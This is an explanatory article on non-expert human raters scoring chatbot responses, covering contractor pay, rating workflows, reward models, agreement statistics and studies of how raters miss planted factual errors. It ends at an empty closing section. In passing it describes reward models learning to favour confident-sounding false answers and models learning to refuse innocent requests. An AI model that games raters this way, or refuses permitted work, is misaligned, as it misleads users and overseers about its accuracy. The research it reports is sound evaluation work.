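# Non-expert raters as judges of the accuracy, truthfulness and verbosity of AI responses

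## Who rates AI responses, and what a rating task looks like

In human evaluation of AI responses, people called raters read what a chatbot has written and judge it, usually by giving it a score. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all use human evaluation, and contractors from other firms do much of the work. Raters follow written guidelines that name the qualities to look for, such as accuracy, truthfulness or suitable length, and explain how to score each one.

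A non-expert rater has no training in the subject of the response being rated, so the same person can be an expert for one task and a non-expert for the next. Someone with a doctorate in history may be an expert on the Thirty Years' War but not on blood thinners, and may well rate responses about both in one afternoon. A response about blood thinners can be fluent, well organized and wrong, and the rater who has to score its accuracy may know no more about the subject than the user who asked.

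### The workforce

Crowd workers sign up on an open platform, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and do small tasks for small sums. TPI's *Dietro le quinte dell'intelligenza artificiale* cites an estimate by the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) that the median earnings of such "microworkers" in developing countries are about two dollars an hour. The estimate covers people who label road signs in photographs as well as people who check sentences, so it doesn't show what people earn for judging chatbot answers specifically. According to the ILO, many of these workers have a university degree, often in science.

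Academic researchers sometimes hire crowd workers too. *LongEval* (2023), a survey of how computer scientists judge machine-written summaries of long texts, found that 9 of 44 papers used Mechanical Turk workers as raters and 13 used graduate students or researchers. Another 11 gave no details about their raters.

Large developers also pay outsourcing firms by the hour for rating, and these firms employ and manage the raters. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reported that contractors at two such firms, Appen and Accenture, earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Workers at a third firm, Hitachi's subsidiary GlobalLogic, have since spoken to reporters in more detail.

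According to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), GlobalLogic divided its raters into two grades. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters" got $20 or more for the same kind of work because they usually had a master's degree or a doctorate. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, citing Wired, reports that GlobalLogic required one of those degrees for the upper grade.

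Pay within that grade depended heavily on whether GlobalLogic hired the rater directly. HR Grapevine (2025), also drawing on Wired, gave $28 to $32 an hour for super raters who were hired directly and $18 to $22 for those who came through subcontractors. This fits well with Fraizer's report a few months earlier that agency workers made around two-thirds of their colleagues' wages (18 is 64% of 28, and 22 is 69% of 32). HR Grapevine's range also implies that some subcontracted super raters earned less than the $20 an hour that Fraizer gives as the minimum for the grade. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article, so these figures come largely from what workers told reporters.

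Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, joined in May 2023 as one of the first 25 super raters, the upper grade. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union put the whole group at around 1,800 people, who rated, labelled and trained for Google's AI products. By May, after hundreds of layoffs, about 1,400 remained, according to Fraizer, and Google's suppliers dismissed some 200 more people later that summer. Google does not publish a count of its AI contractors, but Shannon Wait, an organiser for the union, estimated that there might be as many as 12,000 across seven to ten suppliers. When asked about their conditions, Google said that Hitachi employs the GlobalLogic raters and is responsible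 for them.

Raters are called "super" because of the level of their degree, whether or not its subject matches the responses they rate. Levario's recruiter was looking for teachers, whose training helps them judge whether an explanation is clear but does not help much with checking a claim about kidney function. Google's contractors have also had to rate answers outside their expertise, so a super rater could be a non-expert for much of a working day.

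A newer group of raters comes through talent brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which place coders, lawyers and investment bankers with AI companies, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. If the broker sends them work in their own field, these contractors can be domain experts, meaning people with professional or advanced academic training in the subject of the response.

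### From prompt to submitted score

A task begins when the rater opens a prompt, the text a user typed to the chatbot, and ends when the rater submits a judgement. The steps in between vary by project. Press reports describe two projects in some detail.

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on internal correspondence about a project in which Google's contractors compared Gemini with Claude. They worked on an internal Google platform, rated each answer against several criteria, and had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which model had answered better. Second-hand accounts differ on one of the criteria. Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude* lists truthfulness and verbosity, while Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI* lists truthfulness and comprehensiveness. Verbosity is length beyond what the request needs, so a comprehensive answer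 to a hard question can be long without being verbose.

Contractors on this project began to notice references to Claude on the platform, including a response that contained the sentence "I am Claude, created by Anthropic." Identifying the model can bias a comparison, because a rater who knows which company's model wrote an answer may let their opinion of the company affect the rating.

Safety was also part of the judgements. Contractors remarked in an internal chat that Claude's safety settings were the strictest. Claude refused one prompt outright, and a contractor called a Gemini response a major breach because it included nudity and bondage. Raters cannot work out from the text whether a refusal earns full marks for truthfulness because it contains no false claims, or whether it should beat an informative answer that breaks a rule, so the guidelines have to specify both.

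*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read people's conversations with ChatGPT and critique the chatbot's replies. The article draws on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and real prompts. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes adds a summary of what the user has wanted from the chatbot before, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information from the conversations, but acknowledges that the filter misses some.

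After reading the prompt, the contractor writes down what the user seems to want. This interpretation matters because a response that is accurate on one reading of the prompt can be useless on another. For example, someone who asks whether two medicines "go together" may want to know whether they interact dangerously or what time of day to take them. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT generated for the prompt.

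Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site that reported on the same project, gives the number of responses in a set and the rating scale, which Cox omits. The contractor compares four responses and notes at least three points that match or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects of the model. The contractor then scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the score in writing. Medical, legal and financial responses that cite no sources call for extra care. One contractor in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour from Mercor. That is at least three times the starting wage of a GlobalLogic generalist, but it is one person's account, and others on the project may not earn the same.

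One of the guides defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. Raters therefore judge accuracy and style together in a single seven-point score. A warm answer with a small factual error and a correct but cold one could both score 5, and the difference would appear only in the written critique.

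### Comparing responses and scoring them

The Google task ends in a pairwise comparison, in which the rater says which of two responses is better. Project Lily uses absolute rating, in which the rater scores each response separately on a fixed scale. Both methods are common in academic work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long machine-written text. Of these papers, 22% used pairwise comparison, 22% used Likert scales (graded steps, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), 21% used numeric scales and 26% used yes-or-no judgements. Some papers used more than one method.

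In a pairwise comparison, raters pick the better of two responses. They don't have to decide how good a response must be to score a 5, and a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which response is better. But the result is only relative. If both responses give the wrong dose of a medicine, the rater still picks a winner, and a model that wins 60% of its comparisons may be wrong in most of them.

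An absolute rating can record that both responses are bad, but ratings are comparable only if different raters use the scale in the same way and each rater uses it consistently over time. Showing four responses side by side, as in Project Lily, partly combines absolute rating with comparison. The four scores yield six pairwise comparisons (barring ties), and the rater can compare each response with the other three before choosing a number. Neither method gives raters knowledge they lack, such as which of two doses is correct.

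### Measuring a system and training one

Developers use ratings to train AI systems and to measure whether a new version is better than the last one or a competitor's.

Training usually goes through a reward model. This is a second AI model that learns, from a large stock of ratings, to predict the judgement a rater would give. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so each human judgement ends up standing in for a great many that no human ever makes. With pairwise data, the common recipe takes the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B to be

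1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices that raters actually made. Only the difference between a and b enters the formula. The reward model can therefore learn which of two false answers people like better without learning that both are false.

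When the Gemini–Claude project came to light, Google DeepMind said that it compares model outputs for evaluation and does not train Gemini on Anthropic's models, according to both Techzine and The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*. This distinction mattered legally because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to train competing models with Claude without Anthropic's approval. Project Lily is an example of training, since Cox says its goal is to improve ChatGPT's responses, for instance by making the chatbot flatter its users less.

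The effect of rating errors depends on whether a developer uses the ratings only to measure models or also to train them. In measurement, careless errors in both directions largely cancel out over several thousand tasks, but a bias that most raters share does not, and it can make the wrong model win. In training, the model learns the bias. If raters who cannot check the facts tend to reward a confident tone, the next version of the model will sound more confident, and the same raters will judge that to be an improvement.

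### How to tell whether the ratings are any good

Reliability is how consistently raters give the same response the same score, and validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, illustrates the difference with a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. If both reviewers were told to check only the eligibility rules, they would agree perfectly but would both pass an answer that leaves out the deadline.

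Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but reliable ratings can still have poor validity. This matters most for non-experts, because people without training in a subject often share the same misconceptions about it and may therefore agree on a wrong rating.

Even reliability takes some care to measure. The obvious figure is the percentage of responses on which two raters agree, but two raters who guessed would agree fairly often as well. Kappa is a measure of agreement that takes the guesswork out:

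kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts. Suppose that two raters each read the same 100 answers and each mark 90 of them accurate. Their judgements fall out like this:

| | Rater B: accurate | Rater B: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: accurate | 82 | 8 | 90 |
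| Rater A: inaccurate | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 82 + 2 = 84 answers, or 84%. If each had called nine answers in ten accurate at random, without reading them, both would have said "accurate" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "inaccurate" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11.

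In the bottom row of judgements, Rater A flagged ten answers as inaccurate, and Rater B flagged only two of those ten, where chance alone would have produced one. The client presumably wants to know which answers contain errors, and the two raters agree on almost none of them. Nearly all of the 84% agreement comes from the easy majority of answers, which both raters accepted as accurate.

The same 84% agreement can give a much higher kappa. If each rater marked 50 of the 100 answers accurate, and they agreed on 42 accurate and 42 inaccurate ones, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa depends on how common errors are in the batch and on how the raters behave. When errors are rare, a handful of disagreements can bring it close to zero, so it is safest to read kappa alongside the table of counts.

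Mei and colleagues supply a real case, because they measured agreement among their own annotators, who had to record what each paper reported. On yes-or-no questions the annotators matched the lead authors 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. On multiple-choice questions they matched only 69% of the time, yet kappa was 0.52. More options leave less room for lucky agreement, so a lower percentage can reflect equally good work. (A sample passage later in the same paper, meant as a model of good reporting, gives 73% and 0.54 for the yes-or-no questions, which does not match the methods section.)

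Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, wrote that a low kappa can point to a poorly defined task or to a lack of reliable differences between the texts. They also noted that agreement in this field is usually lower than most scales treat as acceptable, and cited earlier researchers' warning that the highest possible agreement may be the wrong goal because natural language is so varied. This is a fair defence of low agreement when raters judge style, but a much weaker one when they judge factual accuracy, because two raters who disagree about whether a claim is true cannot both be right.

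Researchers often don't report how far their raters agreed. Mei and colleagues started from 9,172 papers at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025, identified 1,891 in which people judged long machine-written text, and read 284 of them in full, all from 2024 and 2025. Only 46% of the 284 reported agreement. The share was 51% among papers that reported more than one rater, so single-rater studies explain few of the omissions. About half of the 284 included the raters' guidelines, and about 30% explained how the researchers resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. The typical study had three raters and 170 judged samples. None of the researchers calculated in advance how many samples they needed.

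Reporting of agreement between raters seems to be improving from a low base. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cited a 2019 review in which 18% of 135 papers reported it, and *LongEval* found that 12 of 44 did, or 27%. The three reviews covered different kinds of paper, so the rise from 18% to the 46% found by Mei and colleagues is only suggestive. Mei and colleagues were also lenient, giving credit for any mention of an item, and they acknowledge that an agreement figure can be unnecessary when raters settle their differences by discussion.

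Half of the papers that described their raters reported using domain experts. Published research and commercial rating draw on different people, and all 284 papers are academic. Tallam suggests that buyers should expect commercial claims of "human review" to be even vaguer, which is a reasonable guess, but no figures support it.

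## What "accurate" and "truthful" mean on a rating form

Two raters can agree that a response is truthful even though one checked whether its claims are true and the other checked whether they match the web page it cites. Rating guidelines draw on four ideas of accuracy and truthfulness, and a response can do well on one and badly on another.

Factual accuracy means that the claims in a response are true. Groundedness means that the sources the response cites, or that the user supplied, support its claims. Truthfulness is a rating-form criterion that covers factual accuracy and, in some guidelines, misleading or invented content. Honesty means that a speaker says what they believe.

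If an encyclopedia misprints the year a bridge opened, and a chatbot repeats the wrong year and cites the encyclopedia, the claim is grounded but inaccurate. A chatbot might also correctly write that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, but credit this to a journal article that does not exist. That claim is accurate but not grounded, and it fails on truthfulness under any guidelines that count invented content as untruthful. A rater who knows some physics wouldn't discover that the article was invented unless they looked for it.

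Accuracy and truthfulness can differ when a response leaves out something important. For example, someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is a good choice for a headache. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen relieves headaches and is available without a prescription. Both statements are true, but the reply omits that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rater who checks only whether each statement is true would have to give the reply full marks.

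Raters cannot score honesty from the text alone. A passer-by who misremembers the timetable and gives a traveller the wrong train time is still honest, while one who makes up a time is dishonest even if it happens to be right. The traveller can't tell whether the answer is honest without knowing what the passer-by believes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they had no way to infer a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) made a similar choice for Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They borrowed the goals "helpful, honest and harmless" from other researchers but replaced "honest"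 with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

OpenAI employed about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluation, in which raters had to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful output "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user".

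OpenAI's examples show how broad this definition is. It covers groundedness, since a summary should contain only details from the text it summarizes, and accuracy, since an output should not make up facts about the world or promote conspiracy theories. It also requires an output to correct a false premise, such as when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The reply "It's not totally clear" fails because it would lead a reader to believe that she went to jail, even though it never says so.

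The raters' form was narrower than the definition. It had a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and eleven yes-or-no fields, one of them for "hallucination". OpenAI used that field for made-up information in closed-domain tasks, where everything in the answer should come from a text the user has supplied. On these tasks InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3. But only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain. For the rest, the form had no field for false statements about the world, so a factual error could show up only in the overall score, unless it also counted as harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness about the world with TruthfulQA, a published set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

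OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they compared outputs to produce training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explained that using the second order in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. They left that to future work, partly because a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests.

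The reward model therefore learned from people told to favour the more helpful output. Suppose one response explains a tax rule clearly and at length but gets the threshold wrong, while another gives the right threshold in a single line. A rater could reasonably pick the long response under the training instructions, but should probably pick the short one under the evaluation instructions. The rater would be following the instructions properly in both cases.

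Even in the final evaluation, raters had to prefer an output that was slightly less truthful or harmless than another if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. If two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm a user. A non-expert may struggle to judge what counts as "slightly less truthful", because someone who spots a mistake doesn't necessarily know how serious it is. A misplaced decimal point, for example, can look minor even when it is a serious error.

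The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, and researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed 73% of the time. If these figures count how often two people preferred the same one of two outputs, and if ties are rare, guessing would give about 50%, and kappa is roughly 0.45 for the training raters and 0.55 for the separate group. That is moderate agreement about which output is better overall, but the figures don't show how often raters agreed that an output was truthful. The screening also had no separate test of fact-checking. OpenAI selected people who flagged sensitive content and ranked outputs much as its researchers did, who wrote good replies to sensitive prompts, and who felt able to recognize offensive speech about various groups.

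### Supported and plausible

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers a question and quotes a passage from a web page as evidence. Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply of the kind a person might give in conversation. They marked it "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

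An answer can be supported without being plausible. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. Its quotation contained that exact sentence, so the answer was supported, but it explained nothing and was not a plausible reply.

DeepMind told the raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model. It also told them not to use Google or any other outside tool, and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. These rules make the task manageable for someone who has never studied the subject, since the rater only has to compare a claim with a short passage. They also make a rating of truth close to a rating of groundedness, meaning whether the passage supports the claim.

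But ratings still depended partly on the rater's own knowledge, because raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know that it was false. Suppose the quoted passage recommends a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. A nurse who knows this should mark the answer as unsupported, while a historian who doesn't should mark it as supported. Both have followed the instructions, so better training in the instructions would not resolve their disagreement.

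Menick and colleagues compared "supported" with "true" by running GopherCite on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of its answers both supported and plausible. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, but with TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.4% truthful. GopherCite's answer to a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you was "wings", supported by a quotation from a page about the company's slogan. Its answer to a question about what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books was "burn them", supported by a quotation from a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

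The raters' comments suggest they could see that these answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format. Hardly anyone has written a web page saying that an energy drink cannot make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer. TruthfulQA consists of trick questions, and the gap is presumably smaller for ordinary ones.

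Sparrow's raters answered similar questions about each turn of a conversation. "Plausible" now meant "reasonable, on topic, could be true", which many false statements satisfy. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer supported and plausible 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues warned that such answers are not necessarily correct, and some of them checked 200 conversations themselves, half of them with Sparrow. They ignored the evidence at first, looked claims up in outside sources and rated them on a five-step scale from "false" to "true". They rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

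The 78% and 80% figures are probably close by coincidence, because they come from different questions and measure different things. The researchers also left out every answer they had marked "unsure". If those answers were more obscure or difficult, the 80% figure makes Sparrow look better than it is.

Anthropic asked less of its crowd workers. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, though testing a link takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. In practice, workers seem to have treated a response as honest if they did not notice a lie in it.

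These documents all date from 2022, and there is less evidence from later years. The leaked Project Lily guides make accuracy part of a single overall score. Press accounts of Google's comparison between Gemini and Claude do not include its definition of truthfulness, so they don't show whether raters had to mark down a true claim with an invented citation.

### One score, a set of boxes, or a verdict on each claim

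Guidelines must also specify what the rater judges. The simplest option is to rate the whole response, as in the 1-to-7 scores for InstructGPT. A form can instead have a yes-or-no box for each type of error, so that a developer can see whether a model invents sources or gives harmful advice. Or the rater can split the response into claims and judge each one.

Narrower questions seem to help raters agree. In an experiment with harmful content, Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same conversations against a list of specific rules, such as a ban on threats, and against one general rule about harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance much as kappa does, was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for the general rule. Harm is a vaguer idea than factual error, so the gain might be smaller for accuracy.

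Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, took claim-by-claim scoring furthest. Their unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Sentences are too coarse for this purpose: ChatGPT's contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. For a response y and a chosen reference source, the factual precision is

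f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so prompts it declines to answer don't affect the score.

Min and colleagues applied the method by hand to biographies that three systems wrote of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into a draft list of atomic facts, which annotators corrected. A second group, freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour, then labelled every fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. Labelling cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. Where two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts. This isn't strictly comparable with the 73% to 77% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, because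 checking a fact against a named source is a different task from choosing the better of two outputs.

The published figures work out only if irrelevant facts are counted in the denominator. For Perplexity, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", with declined requests making up the rest. Its score was 71.5%, but would be about 85% (64.9 / 76.0) without the irrelevant facts. The published score is therefore lowered by irrelevant facts as well as by errors.

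A model's score also depends on how its responses are averaged. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes the score as the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. Taken literally, this means pooling the facts from all the responses, which gives longer responses more weight. If one biography has 9 supported facts out of 10 and another has 20 out of 40, the average of the two fractions is 70%, but the pooled score is 29 out of 50, or 58%.

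An invented example shows how far the scoring units diverge. A British user asks how to take paracetamol for a headache, and the response makes eight claims:

| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paracetamol relieves mild to moderate pain. | True |
| 2 | It also lowers a fever. | True |
| 3 | Supermarkets sell it without a prescription. | True |
| 4 | Americans call it acetaminophen. | True |
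| 5 | The usual adult dose is 500 mg to 1 g at a time. | True |
| 6 | Adults should leave at least four hours between doses. | True |
| 7 | The most an adult should take in 24 hours is 8 g. | False: the usual limit is 4 g |
| 8 | People can take it with or without food. | True |

The response also leaves out an important warning: many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol, so someone who takes both can overdose by accident. A careful rater who knows about both problems might score it like this:

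| Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, 1 to 7 | Perhaps 2, or 5 if the rater goes by the share of true claims |
| Box for "contains a false statement" | Yes |
| Box for "gives harmful advice" | Yes |
| Box for "leaves out something important" | Yes, if the form has one |
| Factual precision | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| Share of essential facts covered | 2/4 = 50% |

In the last row, four facts count as essential: the single dose, the gap between doses, the daily limit and the warning about other remedies. The response gets the first two right. Researchers call the share of essential facts that a response gets right its recall, which FActScore does not measure. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose facts are nearly all correct but which never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting a model's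 score together with how often it declined to answer and how many facts it gave, which helps readers spot a model that gets high precision by saying little.

Precision can also rise when a response includes more claims. If the paracetamol answer added eight true and relevant details about how the drug works, its precision would rise from 87.5% to about 94% (15/16), even though it would still give the dangerous limit. Precision also depends on how the rater splits claims. A rater who treated the dose, the gap and the daily limit as one claim about dosage would count five true claims out of six, or 83%.

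If a rater did not know the correct limit and had no source to check, every method that depends on spotting the error would give a different result. The overall score might be 6, the rater would mark "no" in the first two boxes, and precision would be 100%. Claim-by-claim scoring at least makes the rater consider the daily limit separately. The next section covers the evidence on how often raters then catch such errors.

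### Hard cases

A claim can become false after its source is published. If a response names a health minister who left office last month and quotes a page from last year, it is grounded but inaccurate. GopherCite's evaluation had a similar problem, because the human-written reference answers for one set of questions relied on Wikipedia as it stood in 2018, while the model quoted more recent pages. Two answers about a current record-holder could differ even though both had good support. Guidelines can address this by telling raters to judge every claim as of a specific date, such as the day the user sent the prompt.

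Disputed facts are harder to judge, because FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably argue about whether the source supports a fact, and that different parts of the source do not conflict. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold there, and they advise against using the method for nuanced or debatable claims. Even with biographies, "not supported" doesn't always mean "false". When they re-examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts, 3 were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information was on a different Wikipedia page. Another 7 contradicted the page as a whole, often only in the sense that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned the fact if it were true.

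Good evidence for one side of a dispute can mislead raters. Menick and colleagues point out that a quotation from a single study looks convincing to a rater who doesn't know that other researchers failed to replicate it. A model can also present a majority opinion as settled fact. In their own evaluation, Menick and colleagues took the majority vote of several raters, and they acknowledge that this standard way of cleaning up data can hide real differences of opinion.

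A response may also reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. An example is "January is a summer month in Australia because the Earth is closest to the Sun in January." Both facts are true, but the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. A rater who checks only the two facts gives the sentence 2 out of 2, while one who also counts the causal link as a claim gives it 2 out of 3. GopherCite's definition requires the quotation to support the whole answer, so a quotation that confirmed only the two facts would not be enough. On a seven-point scale, a rater who knows when summer falls in Australia but little astronomy could easily award full marks.

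The paracetamol response gets several trivial facts right but the daily limit dangerously wrong. If it had instead given the right limit but wrongly claimed that only pharmacies sell the drug, the error would probably cause inconvenience at worst. Its precision would still be 7/8, because FActScore gives every fact equal weight. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT handle this case better, since they direct raters to consider which output is more likely to harm the user and to treat medical advice as high-stakes, but they rely on the rater to recognize the harm.

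Weighting the claims is another possible remedy. If the daily limit counted ten times as much as any other claim, the response with the wrong limit would score 7/17, or 41%, and the one with the mistake about pharmacies would score 16/17, or 94%. But somebody would first have to decide that the daily limit deserves a weight of ten and the drug's American name a weight of one, and for most subjects that takes training a non-expert rater lacks.

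## Which factual errors non-expert raters catch and which they miss

In two studies from 2023, crowd workers reacted more to how a response read than to whether its facts were right. To know where the errors were, one study planted them in the responses, and the other collected ordinary responses and checked some of them more thoroughly than the raters did.

### Planted errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions that need no special training, such as how to deal with stress. It answered each question in 12 ways, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one version was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor factual errors and one had about three major ones. The other two had no factual errors, but one had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English and the other had the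 grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that did not follow the instructions given to GPT-4.

The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten hours' sleep and meditation with a guide called John Zen. The major errors could be absurd, as when another answer to the same question recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

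On Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons (12 × 11 × 40), covering every pair of versions in both orders. They could choose a winner or call a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. All had completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a success rate of at least 99%.

Another 20 people compared a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, but they qualified by level of degree, as the "super raters" at GlobalLogic did. They needed at least a master's from an English-speaking country but did not need to have studied the subjects of the answers, so "graduates" is a more accurate name.

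Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess organizations use to rank players. Every version starts at about 1000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. The expected score of version A against version B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (actual score − E), so beating a highly rated opponent earns more than beating a weak one. This is the reward-model formula from the first section on a different scale. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

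| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Graduates, 100 words | Graduates, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

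The crowd workers' Elo ratings were 1025 for the long answers with major errors and 970 for the short correct answers, which gives the wrong answers an expected score of 58% in a head-to-head comparison. The graduates favored the correct answers, 1029 to 892, which gives the wrong answers an expected score of only 31%.

The crowd workers gave some weight to factual accuracy. Among the long answers, they rated the correct ones 66 points higher than those with major errors, which gives the correct answers an expected score of 59%. The graduates rated them 270 points higher, for an expected score of 83%. The crowd workers also hardly distinguished between minor and major errors. Their ratings for long answers with three minor errors and those with three major errors differed by 7 points, compared with 132 points for the graduates.

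Both groups missed single minor errors. One minor error lowered a long answer's rating by 17 points with the crowd and 25 with the graduates, and differences this small may be due to chance. The crowd even rated short answers with one minor error 32 points above short correct ones, which is hard to explain except as noise. The graduates' ratings are even less precise, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons (200 × 2 / 12).

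### Asking about accuracy separately

To isolate accuracy, Wu and Aji repeated the comparisons with three questions instead of one: which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which had better language. They defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency.

The change did not help the crowd workers. On accuracy alone, they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955, a difference close to chance. The change may have helped the graduates, who had rated a long correct answer 25 points above a long one with a single minor error and now rated it 90 points above.

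Neither group judged accuracy separately from other qualities. The long and short correct answers contained no errors, so they should have tied on accuracy. Instead, the crowd workers rated the long ones 93 points higher on accuracy and the graduates rated them 140 points higher, slightly more than the 133-point lead the graduates gave them in the overall comparison. Raters seem to have judged answers that offered more to be more accurate.

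Asking about accuracy separately did help when GPT-4 was the judge. In its overall verdicts, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 to 1096), but on accuracy alone it rated the short correct ones higher (1158 to 993). Wu and Aji had asked GPT-4 each question in a separate query. When they put all three questions into one query, it rated long answers with one minor error above short correct ones for accuracy, the reverse of its ranking when asked separately. The crowd workers had answered all three questions on one screen, so their results don't show whether people would do better if they judged only accuracy.

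### Errors that models make unprompted

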